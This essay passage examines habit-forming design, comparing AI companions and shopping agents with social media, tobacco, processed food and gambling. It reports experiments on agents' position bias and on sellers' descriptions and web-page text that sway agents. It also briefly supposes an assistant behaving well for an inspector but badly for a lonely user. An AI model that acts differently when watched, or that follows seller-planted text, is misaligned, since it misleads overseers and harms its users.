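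A chatbot could also be harder to leave than a video feed. If a man says he should go to bed, a companion chatbot can ask whether he is nervous about tomorrow's interview, while a feed can only offer another video. On the other hand, he probably feels less pressure to use a companion just because his friends do. The trap that Bursztyn and colleagues describe depends on people missing out when they leave, and people miss little by not joining others' private conversations with a chatbot.

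Heavy use is weak evidence of dependence. People may talk to an AI companion more over time because it remembers what they have told it and has become better company. Allcott and colleagues similarly note that habits can reflect learning or an investment that benefits the user. Finding that heavy users are lonelier than other people wouldn't prove much either. The chatbot might be replacing their friends, but lonely people also have more reason to use one, as Becker and Murphy would expect.

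The social media experiments suggest a better test. Researchers could pay a random group of users to talk to their AI companions less for three weeks, then measure how they felt, whether they spent more time with other people, and how much they used the chatbot afterwards. They could offer another group a daily limit. If a user turned down the limit and was lonelier when cutting back, the companion would probably be doing them good, at least in the short run. If they paid for the limit and kept it, that would suggest they wanted to talk to the companion less, which the length of their conversations could not show.

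### Suing over design

Courts have begun to decide whether companies are liable for designs that people find hard to resist. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found in *K.G.M. v. Meta* that Meta and Google had designed their platforms negligently, and awarded the plaintiff $6 million. It was the first of thousands of social media addiction cases to reach trial, according to Allcott and colleagues, and the verdict came a day after another verdict in New Mexico (Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'*, 2026). In June, a judge refused to overturn the Los Angeles verdict (MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026), and by mid-July the companies were appealing (NewsRadio WFLA's *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict*, 2026). A much larger case against Meta began in August. Hutchinson puts the possible damages at up to $1 trillion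 in *Will Meta be found guilty of driving social media addiction?* (2026).

Liability could work like a corrective charge, since a company that expects to pay for the harm its design causes has a reason to change the design. Unlike a tax on hours, it could target particular features. But Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026) argues that experts reject the science behind the verdicts. It also argues that the plaintiffs' lawyers got around Section 230 by describing editorial decisions as product defects. Section 230 is the American law that largely protects platforms from liability for what their users post.

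The scientific objection has some merit. The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual doesn't recognise social media addiction as a disorder. The economists' definition requires only habit and a failure to follow one's own plans, not a diagnosis, and experiments provide good evidence of both. But an average across 2,000 adults can't show that a specific feature harmed a particular young woman.

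Allcott and colleagues propose identifying the features at fault by asking whether users would choose in advance to do without them. A better search tool and automatic play might each add ten minutes a day to the time people spend on a platform, but people would presumably keep the search tool, and some might turn off automatic play. A company could find out by asking users every Sunday which features they want for the coming week. This test suits adults better than the young people at the centre of the policy debate. Adolescents may not yet have settled views about how much social media is good for them, so they may not want a limit even when they need one. New York's SAFE for Kids Act requires platforms to get a parent's consent before showing anyone under 18 an algorithmic feed.

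## What tobacco, processed food and gambling show

Governments were dealing with products that people find hard to resist long before the first lawsuits against social media companies. Cigarettes, ultra-processed food and slot machines are the best-known examples. Critics say companies designed all three to make people consume more than they wanted to, but the evidence is much stronger for some than for others. For each industry, we can ask what it engineered, what it knew, how much of its revenue came from people who wished they could stop, and what reduced the harm.

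### Cigarettes

In 1999, the American government sued the major cigarette companies under an anti-racketeering law. After a nine-month trial, Judge Gladys Kessler ruled in *United States v. Philip Morris* (2006) that they had deceived the public for decades about how harmful and addictive smoking was. Her opinion runs to more than 1,600 pages and quotes the companies' internal documents at length, so it gives an unusually detailed account of how they designed cigarettes.

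A cigarette contains much more nicotine than the smoker inhales, and its design affects how much they take in. Philip Morris researchers identified 57 features that influenced the smoke. Some of the nicotine in smoke is in a "free" form that reaches the brain faster, and making the smoke more alkaline increases the amount in this form. Kessler found that the companies did this deliberately, partly by adding ammonia compounds. It is less clear how well the ammonia worked. *Spectrophotometric determination of ammonia levels in tobacco fillers* cites a study in which smokers had similar levels of nicotine in their blood whatever the ammonia level of their cigarettes, though none of the cigarettes had very little ammonia.

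Tobacco companies knew that their product was addictive. In 1963, the general counsel of Brown & Williamson wrote, "We are, then, in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug." In public, the industry compared smoking to tennis, jogging and hamburgers, and as late as 1997 the chairman of Philip Morris compared cigarettes to Gummi Bears. In 2000, Philip Morris became the first major tobacco company to admit that nicotine is addictive, according to *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction* (Elias, Hendlin and Ling, 2018).

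Many smokers worried about their health, and the companies offered them "light" cigarettes, which produced less tar and nicotine when a machine smoked them. These grew from 2% of American sales in 1967 to 82% in 1998. But people smoke mainly for the nicotine, and a 1972 memo at R. J. Reynolds worked out what this implied. If a smoker adjusts his smoking until he gets his usual amount of nicotine, then

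*tar per day = nicotine wanted per day × tar per unit of nicotine*

Suppose a man wants 20 milligrams of nicotine a day, and an ordinary cigarette gives him 1 milligram of nicotine and 15 of tar (these numbers are invented). He smokes 20 cigarettes and inhales 300 milligrams of tar. A light cigarette yields half as much of each when a machine smokes it in a test. To get his usual nicotine, he can smoke 40 of them, or he can take deeper puffs and cover the ventilation holes with his fingers. Either way, he still inhales 300 milligrams of tar. Consumers were sovereign in the control sense, since their fear of cancer changed what the factories made, but the change did them no good.

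In 2022, 67.7% of the 28.8 million American adults who smoked wanted to quit, as VanFrank, Malarcher and colleagues (2024) report in *Adult Smoking Cessation*. About 53% had tried in the past year, and fewer than 9% had recently succeeded. If the smokers who wanted to quit bought as many cigarettes each as the others, about two-thirds of sales went to people who wanted to quit. Trying to quit is unpleasant, so the number who tried is evidence that many smokers mean what they say about quitting, though Becker and Murphy would doubt it.

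A smoker's decision to start isn't much better evidence of what is good for him, because more than 80% of smokers start before they turn 18. The American Lung Association's *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry* quotes Kessler's finding that the companies' marketing was "a substantial contributing factor to youth smoking initiation". This is compatible with the evidence that television advertising does little for established grocery brands, because a 15-year-old who has never smoked is probably easier to influence than someone who has bought the same soft drink for years.

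Even so, the share of American adults who smoke fell from 42% in the mid-1960s to 9% in 2025. Stobbe (2026), in *America finally crushed smoking—then defunded the playbook*, attributes this to taxes, higher prices, smoking bans, public education and changing attitudes to smoking in public. These overlapped, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. The 2006 ruling can't explain much of the fall, most of which happened before the companies published the corrections Kessler ordered. These included an admission that they "intentionally designed cigarettes to make them more addictive", in the wording on Stops With Me's *Corrective statements*. *Exposure to Court-Ordered Tobacco Industry Antismoking Advertisements Among US Adults* dates the first advertisements carrying such statements to November 2017, after years of appeals.

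Demand for nicotine has been more durable. *The changing face of nicotine use in England* reports that between 2014 and 2024, smoking among people aged 18 to 24 in England fell by 5 percentage points, while vaping rose by 20 points and nicotine use of any kind rose by 10. Vaping is much less harmful than smoking, so young people who would otherwise have smoked are better off, but those who would never have used nicotine now have a habit they may later want to break.

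### Ultra-processed food

Ultra-processed food, a category in the NOVA classification system, covers industrial products such as soft drinks, packaged snacks and many ready meals. *Ultra-processed diets cause excess calorie intake and weight gain* (Hall, Ayuketah and colleagues, 2019) reports the best-known experiment on it. Twenty adults lived in a research hospital in Maryland for four weeks, eating an ultra-processed diet for two weeks and an unprocessed one for the other two, in random order. The two diets offered the same amounts of calories, sugar, fat, fibre and sodium. Participants received about twice as much food as they needed and could eat as much of it as they liked. On the ultra-processed diet, they ate about 500 kilocalories a day more and gained 0.9 kilograms in two weeks.

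*Ultra-Processing or Oral Processing?* points out that participants rated the two diets as equally pleasant. Nobody advertised to them during the trial, and the food was free. Yet they ate more on one diet than on the other. The amount people eat, like the hours of video they watch, can therefore be a poor measure of how much they like a product.

The equal ratings also count against the popular idea that companies have made their food too delicious to resist. *Ultra-Processing or Oral Processing?* suggests that people overeat because the food is calorie-dense and quick to eat. The two diets in Hall and colleagues' trial had the same calorie density only if we include the drinks. If speed and density are the cause, a company could make a ready meal less fattening by giving it a firmer texture and more vegetables, even though it would still count as ultra-processed.

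The trial also had no neutral diet, so we can't tell how much the ultra-processed food raised people's intake and how much the unprocessed food lowered it. A re-analysis of the same data, *Consuming an unprocessed diet reduces energy intake*, emphasises the second effect. In a longer British trial, 55 people with overweight or obesity ate diets that followed official nutritional guidelines. According to *Ultra-processed foods and cardiometabolic risk*, they lost 2% of their weight on minimally processed food and 1% on ultra-processed food.

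A series of three papers in the medical journal The Lancet made a much broader case in November 2025. The first, *Ultra-processed foods and human health* (2025), argues that these products are displacing traditional meals around the world, making diets worse and raising the risk of several chronic diseases. Much of the evidence on disease comes from following people who choose their own diets. *Ultra-Processed Foods Controversy* objects that people who eat a lot of this food may also smoke more, exercise less and have lower incomes, and that statistical adjustments can't rule out these differences as the explanation for the results. The short trials avoid this problem, but they can't measure effects on the heart over 20 years.

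It is hard to say what food companies knew, because no court has published their internal research on anything like the scale of the tobacco case. There is also no good figure for how much of their revenue comes from people who wish they could stop. This is hard to estimate because people don't want to stop eating altogether, and those who want to lose weight may not blame a particular food, such as crisps.

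Most remedies are recent or still under discussion. Food Ingredients First reports proposals for taxes and warning labels, a California ban on ultra-processed food in school meals, and a dispute over how American regulators should define the category. Governments can avoid that dispute by targeting an ingredient. Britain has taxed soft drinks according to their sugar content since 2018, and many manufacturers have cut the sugar to pay less tax.

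### Gambling machines

The anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll spent years talking to gamblers and machine designers in Las Vegas for her book *Addiction by Design* (2012). Many of the regular players she met cared more about staying in what they called the machine zone than about winning. In this state, they stopped noticing time, money and other people. Designers helped them stay there with comfortable seats, fast games and frequent small wins.

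Schüll also describes how the reels on a slot machine can mislead players about the odds. Suppose a reel has 20 positions and one of them is the jackpot symbol. If every position were equally likely, the symbol would land on the winning line 5% of the time and just above or below it 10% of the time. In a modern machine, a computer chooses the result and the reel displays it. The computer might pick a number from 1 to 100, with one number assigned to the jackpot symbol and ten to each of the positions beside it. The symbol would then land on the line 1% of the time and next to it 20% of the time. With three such reels, the chance of a jackpot is one in a million, compared with one in 8,000 if the reels worked as they appear to. Psychologists disagree about whether near misses keep people playing, but the display clearly gives players the wrong idea of their chances.

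Designers in the gambling industry talked openly about wanting people to play for longer, both to Schüll and to each other at trade shows. Casinos used loyalty cards to track what each customer bet. The industry mostly denied responsibility for addiction and blamed it on a small number of vulnerable people.

Those people can provide a large part of its revenue. In a 2010 report, Australia's Productivity Commission, a government advisory body, estimated that people with gambling problems accounted for about 40% of spending on gaming machines. The true share could have been from about 20% to 60%, partly because people are bad at remembering their losses. If one player in 20 has a gambling problem and this group provides 40% of the revenue, each of them spends on average about 13 times as much as a player without a problem. Not everyone with a gambling problem wants to stop, so the 40% estimate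 isn't directly comparable with the two-thirds of smokers who want to quit, but it shows how much revenue a company could lose by helping people with gambling problems.

In 2024, the Lancet Public Health Commission on gambling concluded that gambling does more harm than experts had understood and affects many people who don't gamble, according to *Place your bet on change*, one of whose authors served on the commission. The commission called for stronger regulation, independent of the industry. But laws rarely deal with harm to non-gamblers, such as the children of a man who loses the rent on a slot machine. Ukhova, Marionneau and colleagues (2023) found in *Public health approaches to gambling* that more than 80% of countries allow gambling, and that recent laws in the 33 jurisdictions they analysed focused almost entirely on harm to individual gamblers.

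*Charting a path towards a public health approach for gambling harm prevention* points to taxes, marketing rules and limits on access, which have worked for tobacco and alcohol. Norway changed the product itself, removing its slot machines in 2007 and later allowing slower ones with compulsory limits on losses. Fewer people gambled, and calls to the national gambling helpline fell.

### How well the comparison fits AI

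Tobacco, processed food and gambling are a biased sample of industries that engineer their products, because they became famous for the harm they caused. Bicycle makers also study their customers and test new designs, mostly to their customers' benefit. Still, AI companies share some of the features that made cigarettes and slot machines harmful.

Chatbot companies can test designs on their users. Cigarette companies spent decades studying how nicotine works, but a chatbot company can give two versions to a million people each and find out within days which group comes back more often, without needing to know why.

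AI companies can also know things about harm that outsiders don't. Philip Morris bought a German laboratory to study the effects of smoke, and its chief executive said that working in Europe was relatively free of risk and "unattractive repercussions" at home. The company published four of the 106 studies on secondhand smoke listed in a 1994 internal report. A chatbot provider's records might similarly show how many people say they want to use the chatbot less and then keep talking to it. But a company may not analyse these records, and it has a reason not to if it is liable only for harms it knows about.

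AI companies resemble these industries less closely in how they profit from heavy use. A casino earns more on average with every spin, but a chatbot provider earns more with every conversation only if it sells advertising or charges by the message. The comparison with gambling therefore fits some AI companies much better than others, and how well it fits a company can change if the company changes how it makes money.

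Unlike these products, AI is also useful for many unrelated things. Someone may use the same assistant for her tax return and for company, whereas a slot machine has little use besides gambling. Measures that discourage people from using AI at all would prevent a lot of good along with the harm.

Unlike a cigarette, an assistant can also help people quit. It can remind a smoker why he wanted to stop, or help a gambler block betting sites. But light cigarettes are a reason to be careful when the seller offers this help. Kessler found that the companies' own records showed people switching to light cigarettes instead of quitting, because they thought these were less harmful. A "gentle mode" on a companion chatbot could likewise reassure people into staying when they might otherwise have left. Researchers could test this by offering the mode to a random group of users who say they want to cut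 down, and seeing whether they do.

The effects of AI systems are also harder to inspect because the systems adapt to each person. A regulator can open a slot machine and calculate the odds, which are the same for every player. An assistant might behave well with an inspector and badly with a lonely man at two in the morning. It could also be better for him than a slot machine, by suggesting that he go to bed because it is late. Such suggestions can backfire, as they did on the video platform whose bedtime reminders increased late-night viewing.

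The deepest difference may be that there is no agreed way to measure the harm when AI shapes preferences. Doctors can count lung cancers, and a gambler's losses appear on his bank statement. Harm from food is harder to measure, as the arguments about NOVA show, but researchers can at least track body weight. If an assistant has given a woman a taste for expensive holidays, we may not be able to say whether she is worse off, let alone by how much.

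### Which remedies would carry over

The remedies for tobacco, food and gambling each take advantage of particular features of those products:

| Remedy | What it relies on | Does AI have this? |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes | A unit that roughly tracks harm, such as a pack of cigarettes or a gram of sugar | Mostly not, since an hour of use can be helpful or harmful |
| Marketing bans | Advertising that is separate from the product | Not when the assistant makes the sales pitch itself |
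| Design rules | A product that is the same for everyone and stays the same long enough to test | Only for fixed features, such as spending limits |
| Liability | A recognised harm, and evidence that the product caused it | Sometimes, as with a suicide or a large financial loss |

A tax could work better if it applied to the payments that give companies a reason to steer people. A government can't easily measure how much an assistant has distorted a customer's taste in shoes, but it can measure the commission the provider earned when she bought them. Taxing commissions more heavily than subscriptions would make selling good advice relatively more profitable. The tax would be cruder than one on cigarettes, however, because it would also penalise providers for recommendations that suited their customers.

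Unlike a ban on cigarette commercials, a ban on paid recommendations inside an assistant's answers changes the product itself. The book experiment suggests that such a ban could make a large difference, but it would not stop a system that had learned by itself to encourage spending.

Regulators who write design rules for AI could repeat a mistake made with light cigarettes. Official tar figures came from a smoking machine, but many smokers covered the ventilation holes or puffed harder to get more nicotine, so they inhaled more tar than the machine measured. Similarly, a chatbot could pass a test on simulated users who never get lonely and always leave when they say they will, while real users found it as hard to leave as before. Testing it on volunteers for several weeks would be slower but more informative. The provider might release a new version before the results came in, so the regulator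 would have to keep testing.

Lawsuits are even slower. The US government sued the cigarette companies in 1999, but the signs a court required in about 200,000 shops didn't have to go up until October 2023, according to the American Lung Association. Most chatbots would change beyond recognition in 24 years. In 2005, an appeals court ruled that the government couldn't use the racketeering law to make the companies give up past profits. A separate settlement with American states in 1998 had more effect on prices. Cigarette makers agreed to pay billions of dollars a year and charged more for cigarettes, so the settlement worked much like a tax on smokers.

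Part of Kessler's order would suit AI better. It required the companies to give the government detailed marketing data for ten years and to keep making internal documents from smoking lawsuits public for 15, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *United States v. Philip Morris USA, et al*. A similar rule could require AI companies to share the results of their tests on users, even without a lawsuit. Nobody would have to agree in advance on what counts as harm. For example, outsiders could see that a change had doubled late-night use and then argue about whether that was bad. But conversations are much more private than marketing plans, so the companies would have to share totals and test results without revealing what any one person had said.

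Limits that people set in advance would also carry over to AI assistants, because users decide for themselves what counts as too much. A woman who never wants to spend more than £50 a month on her assistant's suggestions doesn't have to prove that spending £60 would harm her. Norway made gambling limits compulsory, which protects people who would never set one, but someone has to choose the amount. That is easier for slot machine losses, which few people wish were larger, than for spending through an assistant, which may include purchases people are glad they made.

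## Whose preferences an AI shopping agent expresses

Millions of people can now use a shopping agent, an AI system that selects or buys goods on their behalf. They can limit its spending to, say, £50 a month, but that doesn't determine what it buys. If an agent picks a woman's toothpaste, she may never have seen the alternatives, so it isn't clear whose preference the purchase reveals.

### Four sources of a choice

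Suppose she tells her agent to get some toothpaste. Four things can affect which tube arrives:

| Source | Example | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Her instructions | She asks for toothpaste, and nothing more | She can |
| Guesses from her past behaviour | She bought mint last time | She can, if she knows what the agent has inferred |
| The model's own tendencies | It often picks whatever comes first on the page | The developer |
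| Influence by sellers or the platform | A manufacturer rewrites its description, or the shop moves a tube to the top | The seller or the shop |

Suppose a shopper asks an AI agent to buy toothpaste from a shop that sells 64 kinds. Her request rules out none of them. If she asks for a sensitive toothpaste under £4, eight might remain, and her liking for mint might reduce those to four. Something other than her wishes then has to determine which of the four the agent buys. This does no harm if she doesn't mind which she gets. But people delegate shopping largely to avoid thinking about it, so they will often make vague requests even when they would have had a preference if they had looked at the options.

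Past behaviour is an imperfect guide. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo, 2026) cites a test based on 31,865 real online shopping sessions, in which the best model working from a prompt alone predicted a shopper's next action correctly only about 12% of the time. That low score isn't very worrying, because predicting somebody's next click is harder than finding a toothpaste she will like. The models also tended to make more purchases than the real shoppers did, which is more worrying. An agent with this tendency would help all of Galbraith's detergent makers, since they all wanted people to buy more detergent.

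Her record also includes purchases she regrets. If she buys crisps late every Friday and wishes she didn't, an agent that learns from her orders may have them delivered before she feels tempted.

### What agents buy when left to choose

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online shop called ACES and had AI models buy from it. Each page showed eight products, based on real Amazon listings, in two rows of four. The researchers told the models that the customer had no particular requirements and that they should choose what would suit a typical person, so the choice depended almost entirely on the model and the page.

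The models often chose differently. Claude Sonnet 4 picked the Fitbit Inspire fitness watch 45% of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash picked it about 25% of the time. In some categories, the agents never bought certain brands. Two women with the same tastes who made the same vague request could get different watches because they used different software.

Where a product appeared on the page also mattered a lot. The researchers shuffled the products at random and estimated a score, *U*, for each one, where

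*chance of choosing a product = e^U / (sum of e^U over all eight products)*

For GPT-4.1, being in the first column instead of the fourth added 1.122 to a product's score, which multiplies the odds of choosing it by *e*^1.122, or about 3.07. A product with a 10% chance of being chosen in the fourth column would have about a 25% chance in the first. The top row added another 1.045. If all eight products were identical, GPT-4.1 would pick the one at the top left about 37% of the time and the one at the bottom right about 4% of the time.

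All three models favoured the top row, but Claude favoured the two middle columns and Gemini favoured the third and fourth. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference, and neither did replacing the web page with a plain list of data. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model switched from favouring the bottom row to favouring the top.

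The agents followed instructions more reliably than they identified the best product on their own. The newest models almost never exceeded a budget or chose the wrong colour or brand, and telling them to prioritise price made them much more sensitive to it. But among otherwise identical products, GPT-4.1 failed to choose a slightly cheaper one about 9% of the time, and Claude failed to choose one rated 0.1 stars higher nearly 29% of the time.

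The experiment by Allouah and colleagues shows that agents' choices depend on things their owners never mentioned and would probably consider irrelevant. It doesn't show that agents shop worse than their owners would, because the researchers didn't run the same test on people, who also tend to choose what they see first.

### What sellers and platforms can do about it

A "Sponsored" tag made all three models less likely to choose a product. It reduced a 10% chance of selection to 8.9% with Claude, 8.0% with GPT-4.1 and 7.9% with Gemini. This is encouraging because a sceptical shopper would want the tag to count against a product, though the effect was much smaller than most advertisers would fear. However, sellers pay for sponsorship mainly to get a better position. For GPT-4.1, the tag lowered a product's score by 0.248, while being in the top row raised it by 1.045. A sponsored product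 in the top row would therefore still be about 2.2 times as likely to be chosen as an identical untagged product directly below it.

The platform's own endorsement had a larger effect. An "Overall Pick" badge raised the same 10% chance to 24.3% with Claude, 19.9% with GPT-4.1 and 42.6% with Gemini. A platform that awards the badge for quality helps agents choose well, but one that awards it to its own brands could steer agents toward those brands very effectively.

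Sellers can also tailor product descriptions to agents. Allouah and colleagues had a second AI model rewrite one product's description to appeal to the buying agent without inventing features. On average, the product's share of purchases rose by 2.7 percentage points with Claude, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini. Three-quarters of the rewrites made no significant difference, so the averages reflect a few large gains, such as 21.8 points for a mousepad. A seller could presumably keep trying new descriptions until one worked, though its rivals could do the same.

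Buecheler and colleagues measured this kind of influence in money in October 2026. They showed a model two closely matched products, added a sentence to one of the descriptions, and raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. With GPT-4o, calling a pair of headphones a best-seller "chosen by over 10,000 customers" offset a price increase of about 13%, or $17 on a $130 pair. A recommendation from audio experts offset about 20%, but a warning that stock was low offset less than 2%.

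Paying more for a best-seller isn't necessarily a mistake, because its popularity may be a sign of quality. GPT-4o's response to a change of wording is harder to defend. It would accept a price about 22% higher for headphones that "9 out of 10 buyers keep" than for headphones that 1 in 10 buyers returns, although the two descriptions mean the same thing.

Other models gave quite different results. With Claude Sonnet, the best-seller claim and the expert recommendation each offset a price difference of less than 2%, and the scarcity warning made it less likely to choose the product. The results differed partly because Claude's choices were very sensitive to any price difference. Most of the claims had little effect on Jev, a model released in 2026 that gives each option a probability instead of writing an answer. The strongest claim, that a product was the number one best-seller with over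 100,000 customers, offset a price difference of about 15%.

These tests are artificial, because the model had only two products to compare and couldn't look up reviews. GPT-4o is also an old model, but newer ones still seem susceptible, and improvement on one kind of claim is weak evidence of improvement on others. Buecheler and colleagues also cite research in which text on a web page got commercial search assistants to promote one seller's product and disparage its competitors. As more sellers used this trick, the assistants recommended all of their products less often, so in the end even the sellers didn't benefit.

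### When agents' mistakes affect prices

Hayek argued in 1945 that prices gather information scattered among many people. If more people want oranges, the price goes up and growers plant more trees. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh consider agents that do the buying and sometimes get their owners' preferences wrong. They conclude that prices would still reflect what people want if each buyer is too small to affect the price and the agents' errors are independent and average out to zero.

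Suppose 10,000 households each want 10 oranges a week. Each agent orders either four too many or four too few, with equal probability. If *b* is any error that all the agents share, and *εᵢ* is the error peculiar to household *i*, then

*average error = b + (ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₙ) / n*

If *b* is zero, the errors mostly cancel. The households want 100,000 oranges in total, and the agents' combined order will typically be off by about 4 × √10,000 = 400, or 0.4%. Growers get an accurate picture of demand, although each household has the wrong number of oranges. If all the agents also order one orange too many because they run on the same model, the total is 10,000 too high, an error of 10%. It would still be 10% with a million households.

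The condition about size matters because a large buyer's mistakes don't cancel out. If a hotel chain bought a third of all the oranges, an error by its agent could move the price by itself.

ACES gives some reason to doubt that agents' errors will be independent, since every copy of a model has the same tendencies. Shops sell their best positions, so a tendency to choose products in the first column consistently favours the sellers who pay. It needn't distort demand if shops shuffle their products for each customer, because every seller then benefits equally often. A stapler manufacturer could also lose sales after a software update, though nobody's taste in staplers had changed. Consumer sovereignty would still hold in the control sense, but the purchases would partly reflect the software.

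Competition between developers would help, because different models have different biases. If half of shoppers used GPT-4.1 and half used Claude, the advantage of the first column would be smaller than if everyone used GPT-4.1. Both models would still be biased towards the top row.

Mistakes by agents can also benefit their owners. *An Economy of AI Agents* cites research showing that distorted choices can lower prices enough to leave consumers better off overall. Suppose only one company makes a certain kettle, which costs it £10, and every customer would pay up to £30. The company will charge £30. If all the customers' agents refuse to pay more than £25, it will charge £25 instead, because it still profits at that price and would sell nothing at a higher one. An agent that would refuse a £28 kettle misrepresents an owner who would have bought it, but she saves £5 because the company knows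 the agent would refuse.

### A simulation of platforms and sellers

*Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) simulates what might happen if a platform and its sellers both learned to profit from agents' biases. The model has one platform and six sellers of differing quality. The platform decides how much its rankings depend on quality and how much on what sellers pay, and can also hand out badges and place decoys. The sellers choose how much to pay and how heavily to manipulate their descriptions. Each uses software that tries different strategies over 20,000 rounds and learns which are profitable.

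The shopping agent in the simulation is a formula, not an AI model. It scores each product by its quality and price, then adds fixed bonuses for position, badges, decoys and manipulative descriptions. Affonso based these bonuses on research including ACES. A shopper's benefit is the quality of the product they get minus its price.

Their benefit fell by 37% when the platform and the sellers both learned, compared with a market that had honest rankings and no manipulation. It fell by 27% when only the platform learned, and rose by nearly 10% when only the sellers did. It rose because, in the model, better sellers have higher profit margins and can put more work into their descriptions. Heavy promotion can then be a sign of quality, as Nelson argued about soup. Affonso calls the combined effect collusion, although the platform and the sellers don't communicate or agree to anything.

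The sellers' manipulation became harmful only when the platform ranked products entirely by payment. When payment had two-thirds of the weight, the manipulation still helped shoppers slightly. This suggests that regulators should pay more attention to rankings than to descriptions. But the percentages aren't forecasts, because the simulated agent never learns from its mistakes and shoppers can't leave for another platform, as they probably would if a real shop ignored quality altogether. The simulation shows that, given biases like these, the harm can happen without a conspiracy.

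### What a good agent could do

An agent can also protect people from much of the influence that sellers have relied on. It can compare every tube of toothpaste in 20 shops, while a person will usually give up after a few. A glamorous cruise commercial or chocolate by the till won't tempt it. Marketplace's *AI agents that shop for you are changing how retail advertising works* (2026) quotes Koen Pauwels, a marketing professor, as saying that agents are "typically more consistent and rational than we humans are". In the same article, the retail consultant Katherine Black suggests that advertisers might end up bidding to offer the lowest price. That would be much better for shoppers than bidding for their attention.

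Agents could also help people act on what they want after thinking about it. If Thaler and Sunstein's traveller orders his fruit through an agent the night before, he has already ordered by the time he smells the cinnamon rolls. The woman who wishes she didn't buy crisps could tell her agent to stop ordering them, and to wait a day if she asks for them after 10 at night. The agent then doesn't have to choose between her plan and her craving, and she can still get the crisps the next day.

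ACES suggests that current models can carry out aims like these if people state them clearly. Telling the agents to prioritise price also made them less responsive to the platform's badge. So better instructions express more of what the owner wants and also reduce the platform's influence. But people have to know what to ask for, which may be hard for someone like the man whose assistant always picks his films.

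### How many people use them

In September 2026, Meta released Muse, an agent that can run errands such as booking tables and buying goods. *Meta and Amazon discuss ending Muse shopping bot blockade* (Herrera, 2026) reports that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set it up by October. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has said that shopping is Muse's main use. About half of American holiday shoppers told a retail trade group that they planned to use AI in some way.

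Most people who shop with AI probably still decide for themselves. Visits to shopping sites from AI services on Thanksgiving were more than 150% higher than a year before, but the analyst Andrew Lipsman told Marketplace that most people use AI to find products and then click "buy" themselves. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in October that few customers were buying through outside agents because the experience was "still not great". He has an interest in saying so, but his claim fits Lipsman's account.

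Shoppers also reject about six in ten products that AI assistants recommend, according to research reported in *AI is changing how consumers shop, but bad recommendations could cost brands* (Broderick, 2026). Even a good assistant can have a high rejection rate, because someone who looks at five suggested kettles and buys one has rejected 80% of them and may be delighted with her kettle. But the figure shows that people still check suggestions, and that an agent which bought its first suggestion without asking would often buy something its owner would have turned down. A company has less power when it steers a suggestion than when it steers a purchase, as long as the shopper looks at the suggestion properly.

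### Shops that keep agents out

An agent can search widely only if shops let it in. Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop in a customer's Amazon account. In March 2026, a judge ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant out, but the Ninth Circuit appeals court lifted the order on August 4. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the case depended on who "accessed" Amazon's computers under federal and Californian hacking laws. The assistant sends pictures of the customer's screen to Perplexity, which sends back instructions for her browser to follow. The court therefore held that Amazon was dealing with the customer, not with Perplexity. It called the assistant "a tool, not a person", as quoted in McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*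 (2026).

The ruling answers a legal question about access but doesn't establish that the choice of toothpaste was the customer's own. Amazon had argued that the assistant might not find her the best price or product, but the court found Amazon's evidence weak and abstract. ACES suggests the concern has some basis. However, Amazon's own search page also puts sponsored products where people will see them first, and a customer who dislikes her agent's choices can stop using it. The court said a ban "would impair consumer choice", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026).

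The ruling doesn't require shops to admit agents. It left Amazon free to set terms for its customers, and to sue over contracts or other wrongs. In September, Amazon blocked Muse, citing security, privacy and transparency (Bishop's *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, 2026). Some of these concerns are reasonable, since a criminal who tricks an agent that can log in to somebody's account can do a lot of damage. Shopify, whose software runs many online shops, welcomed Muse (Goswami's *Retailers are picking sides on AI shopping agents*, 2026). Walmart admits approved agents within limits that customers set (International Business Times' *How America's Biggest Retailers Are Handling AI Agents*, 2026). Williams Sonoma has banned outside agents and seems to allow only its own, Olive (KQED's *Too Many Bots in the Kitchen?*, 2026).

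Amazon also has a financial reason to keep agents out. Its advertising business brings in $68.6 billion a year, nearly a tenth of its revenue, and an agent could bypass the advertisements. Herrera reports that Amazon and Meta were discussing a deal in November, with advertising and search results among the main issues. Jassy wants a "fair exchange of value", which could mean a fee for each sale, in which case Muse could go on ignoring the advertisements. But if Muse has to give Amazon's sponsored products priority, its users would lose much of the benefit of having an agent, and they might never learn why.

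### A duty of loyalty

Under the law of agency, a person hired to buy a house or a painting breaks a duty of loyalty to the client by secretly taking a commission from the seller. An AI shopping agent is a tool and can't owe anyone a duty, so the duty would have to fall on the company that provides it.

Legal scholars have proposed similar duties for companies that hold people's personal data. Jack Balkin compares these companies to doctors and lawyers, who may not use what they know about patients and clients to harm them. Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog have argued for a duty of loyalty in privacy law. Lina Khan and David Pozen object that a company's directors already owe duties to its shareholders, who may profit from the very practices that harm users. The objection is weaker for a provider that earns all its money from subscriptions.

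The provider of a shopping agent could have a fairly specific duty to ensure that payments from sellers don't affect what the agent chooses. A regulator with access to the system could give it the same request and the same products many times, changing only which seller pays the provider. If the choices change, the provider has broken its duty. The regulator can run this test without knowing which product is best for the customer or whether her preferences are really her own.

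The test wouldn't catch GPT-4.1's preference for the first column, because nobody paid for it, and the bias is closer to carelessness than disloyalty. A provider could reduce the problem by shuffling the products before the model sees them, so that shops could no longer sell positions that give a product an advantage. Allouah and colleagues suggest publishing each model's biases, which would let customers compare agents and give developers a reason to fix the biases.

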